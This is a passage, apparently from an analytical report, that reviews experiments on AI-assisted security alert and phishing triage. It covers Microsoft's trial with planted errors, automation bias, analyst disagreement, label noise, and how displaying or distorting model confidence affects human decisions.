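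The probability of an attack is below the 0.075% threshold, so the software can close the alert. Suppose, however, there is a 10% chance that the logs are missing, in which case the search comes back empty whether or not there was an attack. The chance of an empty search during an attack rises from 3% to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 12.7%, and the probability of an attack after an empty search rises to 0.26%, so the alert needs a review. Even a 1% chance of missing logs would raise the probability above the threshold. If the logs are certainly missing, the search provides no information and the probability is still 2%, or possibly higher, since intruders sometimes delete logs.

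The searches in Tsegai and colleagues' five original approaches were close to that worst case. Together, the five approaches dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of them (18.4%) belonged to the attack. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole test, so an alert closed after an empty search was about as likely to be part of the attack as one picked at random. The empty search should therefore have added nothing to the model's confidence.

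AIDA records a failed search separately from one that ran and found nothing, and it does not count an empty result as a harmless explanation for an alert. Even so, four of its seven missed attacks followed at least one empty search. A SOC could have the software run a quick check for any record from the same machine in the same hour. If there is none, the logs are probably missing, and the alert should go to an analyst regardless of the model's stated confidence.

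## Experiments with analysts who have AI help

Passing a doubtful alert to an analyst helps only if the analyst notices when the software is wrong. The tests described so far either left analysts out or assumed that they catch every error they receive. In experiments with real analysts, those who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict caught far fewer attacks than those who saw no verdict.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

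The most useful experiment is a randomised trial of an AI agent that sorts reports of phishing, which is email that impersonates a trusted sender to steal passwords or install malware. Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and most of the reported emails are harmless. The agent in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) labels each reported email malicious or not malicious and gives a short explanation. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent and ran the trial.

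Microsoft had already run trials of a more general assistant. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024), Edelman, Bono and colleagues reported large gains in speed and accuracy on four tasks, including summarising incidents and analysing scripts. In the phishing trial, Bono planted errors in the agent's verdicts to see whether analysts would catch them.

Bono randomly assigned 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails:

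- The Control group (52 analysts) had no AI help and saw the emails in random order.
- The Aware group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had called malicious first.
- The Blind group (59) saw the emails in the same kind of order as the Aware group, but nobody told them that an AI had sorted the queue.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so the errors had to be artificial. To create a false "not malicious" verdict, Bono reversed the verdict on a real phishing email and attached a generic explanation that suited the email's content. For example, a phishing email that impersonated Microsoft 365 got the explanation written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

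Each queue had five malicious emails and 20 harmless ones, and the agent's verdicts included one planted false positive and one planted false negative. The agent therefore appeared to have 80% precision and recall, close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its not-malicious verdicts were correct. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, and their pay also depended on speed.

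In normal use, the agent automatically closes reports it judges to be false alarms and leaves those it judges malicious open for an analyst, according to Microsoft's documentation. In the trial, the analysts judged all 25 emails. Bono then combined their answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest to calculate what automatic closure would have achieved.

### Where the time saving came from

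With automatic closure, the Aware group found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group. That figure assumes an agent that makes no mistakes and a queue in which 12% of emails are malicious, as in Microsoft's sample. The gain shrinks if the agent makes errors or if more of the emails are malicious:

| Agent's precision | Malicious share of all reports | Malicious emails found per minute, compared with Control | Increase in the malicious share of the queue |
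|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 6.5 times | 8.5 times |
| 80% | 12% | 5.0 times | 6.8 times |
| 100% | 20% | 4.0 times | 5 times |
| 80% | 20% | 3.1 times | 4 times |

The last column shows how much the queue changes when the agent removes the emails it considers harmless. If 12 in 100 reports are malicious and the analyst opens only those 12, the analyst spends nearly all their time on malicious emails, even if the agent doesn't improve their judgement. The gain per minute is smaller than the change in the queue, mainly because analysts spent longer on each malicious email.

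Bono separated the two effects by applying the same automatic closure to the Blind group's answers. Sorting and filtering the queue accounted for 83% of the 6.5-fold gain, and seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations accounted for the other 17%. A team could therefore get most of the time saving without showing analysts the agent's reasoning.

The number of malicious emails found per minute is an incomplete measure because Bono's formula for it includes the agent's precision but not its recall. An agent that flagged only the most obvious tenth of phishing emails and closed the rest could score just as well.

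With an error-prone agent and automatic closure, the Aware group's recall was 70%, compared with 79% for the Control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimated the drop at 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and concluded that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. But Bono had suggested that a difference of up to 3 points either way was acceptable, and the estimated drop is larger than that. In a trial of this size, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that recall did not drop. Analysts confirmed 88% of the malicious emails that the agent flagged, so the agent would have to flag about 90% of all malicious emails to match the Control group's recall.

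The reported gain in precision also comes partly from the experiment's design. Under automatic closure, an analyst can raise a false alarm only by agreeing with a false alarm from the agent. An error-free agent raises none, so precision is 100% however careless the analyst is.

### What analysts did with wrong verdicts

The planted errors had very different effects depending on their direction:

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong, verdict shown (Aware) | Analysts wrong, no AI (Control) |
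|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | malicious (right) | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | not malicious (wrong) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | not malicious (right) | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |

Incorrect "not malicious" verdicts from the AI raised the share of phishing emails that analysts missed from 17% to 46%. Correct "not malicious" verdicts cut the false alarm rate from 35% to 14%. Both differences were statistically significant, unlike the two for "malicious" verdicts.

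Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. They spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the Control group did, which supports this conclusion. But each analyst saw only one false "malicious" verdict, so the comparison is based on about 30 mistakes among 56 people and 25 among 52. Such small numbers are compatible with anything from a modest benefit to an increase in errors of about 25 percentage points.

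The effect of false "not malicious" verdicts is much clearer, at about 26 misses among 56 people compared with 9 among 52. It resembles one of the two forms of automation bias that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, in which people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. (In the other form, they act on its incorrect advice.)

Some of this reliance was reasonable. Under the scoring rules, an analyst should have called an email malicious only if the chance that it was malicious exceeded 20%, and Bono had told the Aware group that this chance was 5% after a "not malicious" verdict. An analyst with no strong evidence either way did best by agreeing with the agent. In a SOC, a missed attack may cost hundreds or thousands of times as much as a review, so the same habit could cost far more there.

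The order of the queue may also have contributed. The Aware group saw the wrongly cleared phishing email between sixth and last, among 19 harmless ones, while the Control group could see it at any point. The Blind group had the same ordering but didn't see the verdicts, so comparing it with the Aware group would isolate the effect of seeing a verdict. But Bono reports the planted-error results only for the Aware and Control groups.

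A smaller experiment suggests that the wording of a verdict matters too. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model assistants with non-experts, 34 judging emails and 24 judging network traffic. With the assistants, participants had fewer false positives on the emails and missed fewer intrusions in the traffic. However, they accepted definite-sounding answers more readily, right or wrong, which amplified their errors when the assistant was wrong. Each person judged only three emails or two traffic samples with help, and everyone in the traffic test worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement on traffic. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), which tested ways of displaying explanations and confidence, likewise found that novices sometimes accepted written explanations uncritically.

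### Should people skip the emails the agent calls harmless?

Bono argues that they should. Analysts usually agree with the agent about these emails, so reviewing them takes a lot of time and adds little protection. This argument can be checked against the trial's error rates.

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 200 of them malicious, and the agent has a precision and recall of 80%. It flags 200 emails, of which 160 are malicious and 40 harmless. It calls the other 800 harmless, but 40 of them are malicious. The team has three options for those 800 emails:

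| Treatment of the 800 emails | Malicious emails recovered (of 40) | False alarms (of 760) | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close automatically | 0 | 0 | none |
| Review with the verdict shown | about 22 | about 106 | about 25 hours |
| Review without the verdict | about 33 | about 266 | about 32 hours |

The times use the trial's averages of roughly two minutes per email. (Bono labels these averages as seconds, but they match the totals for a 25-email queue only if they are minutes.)

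Analysts would recover more than half of the phishing emails that the agent missed, even when shown its wrong verdict. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that reviewing these emails offers minimal protection. The argument for automatic closure has to rest on the analyst time and false alarms that review involves. Review takes about an hour of analyst time per recovered email whether or not analysts see the verdict, and each recovered email comes with about five false alarms if they see it or eight if they don't.

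Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed email does. An hour would be well worth spending if the loss were close to the $50,000 in the earlier review example. The average loss from a reported phishing email is probably much lower, since the employee who reported it was already suspicious. But colleagues may have received the same email and believed it, and closing the report leaves their copies in place.

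Whether to skip reviewing the emails the agent cleared also depends on its recall. If the agent caught 99% of the 200 malicious emails, it would miss only two, and analysts who saw its verdicts would find about one of those in 25 hours of review. Skipping the review would then make sense for most teams. With a recall of 80%, Bono's recommendation looks premature for an organisation that faces costly phishing attacks.

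The artificial errors probably make review look better than it is. Bono created the false "not malicious" verdicts from phishing emails that the agent had recognised. Emails that fool a real agent are probably better imitations and would probably fool more analysts too, so the true number recovered may be well below 22 or 33.

If the agent also gave a useful confidence score, analysts could review only its least certain verdicts, rather than all 800 emails or none. In Herzog and colleagues' Android tests, the least certain 12% of verdicts contained up to about 30% of the errors. With ranking that good, analysts who reviewed 96 of the 800 emails without seeing the verdict would recover about ten phishing emails in four hours, or one every 23 minutes. The trial showed analysts only the verdict and its explanation, so it didn't test whether the agent's confidence is good enough for this.

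If analysts know that a queue contains only emails the agent has cleared, they know the agent's verdict on every one. To hide the verdict, the team would have to mix these emails with flagged ones and remove the labels, as Bono did for the Blind group.

The phishing agent's successor, Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent*, also handles some cloud alerts in a preview version, according to its documentation. The trial provides no evidence about closing those alerts automatically, because the agent's recall, the base rate and the harm from a miss could all be different for them.

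### What a cleaner queue does to an analyst

An agent that filters the queue also changes the mix of cases that analysts see. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the effect of that mix without any AI. They asked 52 volunteers, recruited through computing email lists, a university security office and two security courses, to act as junior analysts. Each alarm concerned an account that had logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between logins. The volunteers could consult a guide with typical travel times and advice on telling real attacks from harmless causes, such as VPNs that disguise a user's location.

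One group saw 25 real attacks and 25 false alarms. The other saw 7 attacks and 43 false alarms, so 86% of its alarms were false. The results from 51 usable participants were:

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Attacks escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were attacks (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Decisions that were right (mean) | 75% | 76% |
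| Time per alarm (mean) | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The difference in base rate is enough to explain the drop in precision, though Layman and Roden suggest the drop may come from differences in what participants had grown used to seeing. Their averages imply that the first group escalated about 28% of its false alarms. If people with the same habits had received 7 attacks and 43 false alarms, they would have escalated about 5.5 attacks and 12 false alarms, for a precision of 31%, almost the same as the second group's median. Both groups made the right decision about three-quarters of the time, so a queue with fewer false alarms doesn't seem to have improved judgement.

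The group with more false alarms took 37% longer per alarm, perhaps because false alarms take longer to rule out or because participants saw too few attacks to learn to recognize them. Filtering out false alarms may therefore also save time on the alarms that remain.

The experiment leaves open whether people miss more attacks when nearly all alarms are false. The difference in attacks escalated was not statistically significant, but each person in the second group saw only seven attacks, so a single miss changed their score by 14 percentage points. Layman and Roden cite an earlier phishing experiment in which people got worse at detecting attacks only when 99% of the emails were harmless. The share of false alarms in real queues is often closer to 99% than to the experiment's 86%, and analysts work through them for months rather than an hour.

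### When the AI writes the first draft

Analysts also use AI to write up incidents after investigating them. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, with 18 of the company's security analysts and 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, write a short summary of each incident from the investigation notes.

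Analysts first compared the AI summaries with those that colleagues had written at the time. They preferred the human version in 61% of 211 comparisons. They found factual errors in the AI summary in 42% of comparisons and missing details in 35%. One AI summary gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware, and another included a claim, unsupported by the notes, that a project's owner was working to improve security. Analysts pointed out factual errors in only 4% of the human summaries, but they often found that the human had left out relevant details that the AI had included.

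In the next part, analysts edited 75 AI drafts and wrote other summaries from scratch. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant. Analysts may have spent most of that time reading about an unfamiliar incident, which the analyst who had investigated it wouldn't need to do. They reported correcting at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts.

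Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited drafts in 77% of cases and the originals in 11%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the AI. Analysts had written the originals during real investigations, possibly in a hurry, while participants in the study were paid and had instructions on what makes a good summary. A fairer comparison would have used the summaries that participants wrote from scratch in the same experiment. The ratings also measured preference, so they don't measure how many of the AI's false statements survived editing.

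One participant valued writing summaries as a chance to check that the investigation had answered all the original questions. An analyst who edits a fluent draft may skip that check. Kramer and colleagues recommend that teams regularly review a sample of summaries, including some written without AI, since tired analysts may let errors through.

### A study of one company's product

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports a larger experiment on full investigations. The alliance, an industry non-profit, randomly assigned 148 security staff to work manually or with a product from Dropzone AI. Each person investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and one about repeated failed logins.

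People using the product finished the first investigation 45% faster and the second 61% faster, and the published accounts agree on these percentages. Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* gives the times as 58 minutes instead of 105 for the first investigation, and 30 instead of 78 for the second.

They don't agree on accuracy:

| Source | First alert, manual → with AI | Second alert, manual → with AI |
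|---|---|---|
| Dropzone AI | 68% → 97% | 63% → 85% |
| Virtualization Review | 86% → 97% | 81% → 85% |

The second row comes from Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). The Cloud Security Alliance reports gains of 22% for the first alert and 29% for the second in its press release, but Dropzone AI's figures work out to gains of 29 percentage points for the first and 22 for the second. The gain on the second alert could be as small as 4 points, depending on the account, so the accuracy results are hard to rely on.

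Dropzone AI describes the study as "commissioned by Dropzone AI", while the alliance describes the company as a corporate member that supported the project without influencing its content. The alliance's own analysts evaluated the data, but the company's involvement is a reason to repeat the study independently.

Even if the accuracy figures were settled, they would be of little use for judging automatic closure. The alliance chose escalated alerts that needed a person to validate a malicious finding, so the results don't measure how often the product would wrongly dismiss an attack, or whether analysts would notice.

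Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale. Virtualization Review takes this as a sign that the AI did not give analysts false assurance. But if the manual group really was less accurate, its members had less reason to be as confident as the group with AI help. In Layman and Roden's experiment, two groups with very different precision also had the same average confidence. Analysts' stated confidence may need calibration as much as a model's does.

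### When analysts disagree about the same queue

All of these experiments score analysts against an answer key. In a working SOC, the answer key usually consists of earlier analysts' verdicts, and another analyst might have reached different ones.

In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) gave three analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company the same 2,000 alerts. The analysts could escalate an alert, dismiss it or ask for more information. According to the company's existing labels, 49.6% of the alerts were threats.

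| Analyst | Alerts escalated | Labelled threats escalated | Escalations labelled as threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 62.2% | 99.9% | 79.7% |
| A2 | 17.2% | 4.8% | 13.9% |
| A4 | 24.2% | 25.1% | 51.3% |

Some of their verdicts would match even if they had answered at random. Ignoring requests for more information, two people who escalate 62.2% and 17.2% of alerts at random would both escalate 10.7% and both dismiss 31.3%, so they would agree on 42%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

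κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The three analysts averaged −0.021.

Working so quickly probably lowered agreement further. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, or 1.35 seconds per alert, so the analysts must have sorted many alerts in bulk by type. Agreement was better on two sets of alerts that models had selected, with kappas of 0.42 and 0.59, though those sets contained different alerts. The low agreement is better evidence that analysts apply different rules than that they disagree after careful investigation.

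The differences remain when analysts work more slowly. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (2025), Kersten, Beelen and colleagues watched five junior analysts think aloud through 400 investigations in a commercial SOC. The process varied by analyst and alert type, and analysts often relied on assumptions without considering all the relevant evidence. In earlier work by Kersten and colleagues, following a set order of evidence raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%, which would take an analyst who is right 60% of the time to 80%.

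These differences also affect the review threshold from the earlier formula, r ÷ (h × L). If a review costs $30 and the loss is $50,000, the threshold is 0.06% for A1, who escalated nearly all the labelled threats, and 1.25% for A2, who escalated hardly any. If the labels are right, whether an alert is worth reviewing could depend mostly on which analyst is on duty.

### What disagreement does to calibration

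A team that calibrates a model against analysts' verdicts is comparing the model's probabilities with how often analysts *called* something an attack. A model that gave every alert in Ghifiardi and Rachman's set a 50% probability would look almost perfectly calibrated against the company's labels, but it would be 12 percentage points too low against A1's escalations and 33 points too high against A2's.

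Small labelling errors can also overwhelm the low probabilities that matter for automatic closure. Let p be the true share of attacks in a group of alerts, h the share of attacks that analysts recognise, and f the share of harmless alerts that they label as attacks. The labels then give

observed frequency = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 10,000 alerts contain five attacks, so p is 0.05%, and analysts recognise 80% of attacks but mislabel 1% of harmless alerts. They label four attacks correctly and about 100 harmless alerts as attacks, so the observed frequency of attacks is 1.04%. A team that calibrated its model to these labels would raise the predicted probability about twentyfold, far above the 0.075% review threshold, and would stop closing alerts that it could safely close.

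In principle, the team could correct for the errors by solving for p:

p = (observed frequency − f) ÷ (h − f)

In practice, it would need to know f almost exactly. If it estimated f at 0.9% instead of 1%, it would calculate p as 0.18%, more than three times the true value and on the wrong side of the threshold. A better remedy is to have a second analyst carefully re-examine the 104 alerts labelled as attacks. This removes most of the false labels with little extra work, but it doesn't find the attack the first analyst missed.

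Missed attacks make a model look better than it is, especially when analysts have seen its verdicts. In the example with 800 cleared emails, 40 are malicious, so the agent's "not malicious" verdicts are 95% correct. Suppose analysts review these emails with the verdicts shown, and a second analyst removes every false alarm. The labels then mark only the 22 malicious emails that the first analysts caught, so the verdicts appear to be 97.3% correct. Calibrating to those labels would make the agent overconfident, because its wrong verdicts influenced the analysts who checked them.

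*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, acknowledges that the assistant's reasoning influenced analysts, so their verdicts could not independently test its accuracy. The analysts also chose which alerts to bring to it, so those alerts were not a random sample. The study suggests hiring independent analysts to redo some of the cases.

Collecting more labels helps only if the errors are random. Chudasama and colleagues distinguish random label noise, in which an independent process corrupts a correct label, from cases where the label "benign" was never verified against the evidence an analyst would use. Analyst A2's verdicts look more like a different policy than noise, because only 13.9% of A2's escalations were labelled threats, while a random selection would have contained about half. Collecting more verdicts from A2 would therefore reproduce the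 same policy.

The company's labels may themselves follow a policy built into its software. Ghifiardi and Rachman found that the category assigned by the alert system almost perfectly separated alerts that analysts had labelled as threats from the rest. They warn that past verdicts may have shaped those categories, in which case a model trained on them would partly be learning the company's old habits. (A simple model that used the category along with six other features separated the alerts much less well, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.)

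Staged attacks avoid the circularity because the team knows the right answer before anyone reviews the alerts. Kersten and colleagues replayed the network traffic of ten attacks through a working SOC's sensors, which produced 22 attack alerts without harming any machine. A team can do the same and have analysts judge the alerts without seeing the model's verdict, to measure h directly. For ordinary alerts, two analysts can independently judge a random sample, and a third can settle disagreements.

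These experiments also need a written definition of an attack. The SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied dismisses failed attacks on machines exposed to the internet and escalates successful ones. Another SOC might label both as threats. A model calibrated at one SOC would give the wrong probabilities at the other, even if every analyst followed their SOC's rules perfectly.

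## Experiments on showing people a model's confidence

Analysts in Bono's phishing trial missed 46% of the phishing emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% of similar emails without AI. They never saw how confident the agent was. A warning that a verdict was doubtful might have made them look harder. Most experiments on such warnings use members of the public and tasks unrelated to security. They suggest that people respond to a confidence signal, but that their decisions don't always improve.

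### Confidence that matches the answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right.

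On eight puzzles, the confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. On seven it was the reverse, and on five it was medium. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the first group but by only 2 points on the second.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matched cases "calibrated", but calibration usually describes many answers taken together. The simulated AI was right half the time, so labelling every puzzle 50% would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped people choose which advice to trust. The experiment is therefore at least as informative about ranking quality, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as it is about calibration.

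The gap also follows almost automatically from people's habit of accepting confident advice more readily. When advice is wrong, the mismatched cases are exactly the high-confidence ones, so the study can't separate the effect of mismatch from that of high confidence. Its measure of automation bias was 0.46 for both mismatched and high-confidence advice, and 0.14 for both matched and low-confidence advice.

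The two sets also contained different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty. Nobody saw the advice without a confidence label, so it is unclear whether labels of this kind are better than none.

Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice, with averages of 2.48 and 1.87 on a four-point scale. Average ratings for matched and mismatched advice differed by only 0.12. A SOC that chose the product its analysts rated most useful might end up with the most confident one.

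### When people follow the signal and decide no better

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) used a real model with well-calibrated confidence. In the study, 72 online workers judged from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some of the workers saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people.

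When participants couldn't see the model's confidence, they relied on the model about equally often at every confidence level. Showing it led them to rely on the model much more when its confidence was above 80%, as a designer would hope, but didn't improve their final accuracy.

The likely reason is that the participants and the model found the same cases hard. The model was right 75% of the time and participants working alone were right 65% of the time, and the model was more accurate than they were at every confidence level. A low score gave participants a reason to use their own judgement in cases where it was even less accurate than the model's.

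The same could happen in a SOC. In the earlier deferral example, the model was unsure about encrypted traffic, but analysts did even worse on it. A low score is more useful when analysts know something the model doesn't, such as an employee's travel plans. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants such an advantage by hiding marital status from the model, but this only lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 83%. With nine people in each of eight conditions, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest gain.

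Explanations did no better. Zhang and colleagues showed nine more people a chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction, and found no effect on when they relied on the model. Nine people are too few to be conclusive, but two later experiments had similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and adding an explanation did not raise it further. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining a verdict, or the uncertainty about it, changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. Their confidence rose by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale when the AI was more certain.

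### Why exaggerated confidence can help

The participants who reached 49.8% knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by copying it. People often underuse good advice. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried to correct this by overstating the model's confidence in its advice.

They used four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated. The researchers modelled how people responded to it, then looked for the distortion that would make their final answers most accurate:

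displayed confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(α × |z| + β)))

Here z is the raw score behind the calibrated confidence. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the calibrated number. A higher β raises the lowest confidence the display can show without changing the recommended answer. With β = 1, the displayed confidence never falls below 73%.

The researchers recruited 50 people in the United States for each task and randomly assigned them to see either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings task and 1.7 on the cities task.

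The advice was right on 78–90% of questions, compared with 64–73% for people working alone, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. The gains were larger on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and say it isn't currently suitable for practical use.

It would be especially risky in triage, where decisions depend on very small probabilities. With α = 1 and β = 1, a true 0.2% chance of an attack would appear as 0.074%, just under the 0.075% review threshold in the earlier example. An analyst who applied the threshold correctly would close an alert that should have been reviewed. Fregosi and colleagues' results suggest the same danger, since participants were more likely to give up a right answer when wrong advice came with high confidence.

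### Human-aligned calibration

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can lead a sensible person to the wrong decision. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* for people who treat a higher score as a stronger reason to act. This happens because the person also has a hunch, and the same score may mean different things depending on that hunch.

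In this invented example, a model gives each of 1,000 alerts a 1% chance of being an attack and each of another 1,000 a 5% chance. Analysts form an opinion of each alert before they see its score.

| Model's score | Attacks when the analyst is unworried | Attacks when the analyst is suspicious | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 of 950 (0.4%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| 5% | 10 of 500 (2%) | 40 of 500 (8%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

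The model is perfectly calibrated and the analysts' suspicions are informative, but among the alerts that worry the analysts, attacks are more common when the model's score is *lower*. This can happen when the score and the suspicion share a cause. If both come from a login in a foreign country, the suspicion adds little information beyond the score. If an analyst is suspicious despite a low score, it may be because the analyst has information that the model lacks, such as that the employee is at a nearby desk.

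If isolating a machine is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack is above 10%, the best policy is to isolate the 50 machines where the analyst is suspicious and the score is 1%, and to leave alone the 500 where the analyst is suspicious and the score is 5%. An analyst who takes a higher score as a stronger warning would not do that. They could isolate all 550, only the 500 with a 5% score, or none, and each of those choices is worse.

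Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model's confidence human-aligned if attacks never become rarer as the model's score, the person's own suspicion, or both increase. The maximum alignment error is the size of the worst violation, and it limits how much a sensible person can lose by trusting higher scores more. In the example, it is 12% − 8% = 4 percentage points.

The remedy is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the analyst's confidence. A suspicious analyst would then see 12% and 8% instead of 1% and 5%, and an unworried one would see 0.4% and 2%. This requires analysts to record an opinion before they see the score, and it requires enough confirmed attacks at every level. The 0.4% in the table is based on four attacks, so the true figure could easily be 0.2% or 0.8%.

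The 2023 paper tested the idea on existing data from 471 people doing the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People with advice outperformed the model alone only on the cities task, where alignment was best. This is weak evidence because there were only four tasks and they differ in many other ways, a limitation noted in the paper.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) followed up with an experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The researchers varied how well participants' hunches matched the AI's probabilities by controlling which cards they saw.

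The AI was perfectly calibrated in all three main groups, but the results differed. When a participant's first guess was not the best one, the final guess was the best one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two well-aligned groups than in the badly aligned group. This is good evidence that calibration alone isn't enough. Recalibrating the AI to participants' confidence, as a remedy for poor alignment, cut the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points. For a SOC with few confirmed attacks, that is a small improvement for a lot of data collection.

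### Two studies with security alerts

Chowdhury and Tanvir say that few studies have examined how such displays affect escalation decisions. The two available studies have serious weaknesses. Chowdhury and Tanvir's own test of cost-based advice was a simulation without analysts.

Rajhans tested four displays on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. The first was a bar showing the AI's confidence, and the second was a written reason of two or three sentences. The third was a counterfactual, which stated what would have changed the verdict, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. The fourth showed the confidence bar and let users open the reasons underneath. Each participant judged four alerts with each display.

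| Display | Alerts judged correctly | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Bar with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The best display produced about 17 more correct answers out of 96 than the worst. Rajhans reports this difference as highly significant (F = 18.4), but that is hard to reconcile with the design. If someone judges about three-quarters of alerts correctly, their score will vary by roughly 22 percentage points from one set of four alerts to the next through chance alone. The reported F implies variation of only about 9 points. With variation of 22 points, the same averages would give an F of just under 3, which is borderline significant.

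Nobody in the study worked without AI, so even the 82% might be no better than unaided judgement. Rajhans uses "trust calibration" to mean a score on a questionnaire about trust in automation, where a higher score means more trust, whether or not the AI is reliable. The study is a reasonable source of ideas for displays (Rajhans calls its guidelines preliminary), but weak evidence that one display is better than another.

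Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people triage a sequence of alerts in a simulated SOC, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. They report that some participants gradually came to accept nearly all of the advice, while others met a misleading recommendation early on and kept overriding the AI even after its advice improved. Assertive wording also made participants more likely to accept a recommendation.

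These findings are plausible. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a model's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy both affected trust more than the confidence attached to each prediction. But Malamas and Koutras give no sample size, effect sizes or statistical tests. They also compare participants who met an early error with those who didn't, even though they say everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same system behaviour. If so, everyone met the same errors, and the comparison may be between people who noticed them and people who didn't.

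### Whether expertise protects

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

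After adjustments for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. (The unadjusted rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower largely because they also count trials in which the advice was right.)

Military training is one possible explanation, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, hardly better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. The statistical adjustment accounts for this difference in skill only in part, because each practice score came from just five aircraft. The groups also answered in different years, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

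Although the cadets were better at resisting wrong AI advice, they were no better at accepting right advice. Both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of the trials analysed.

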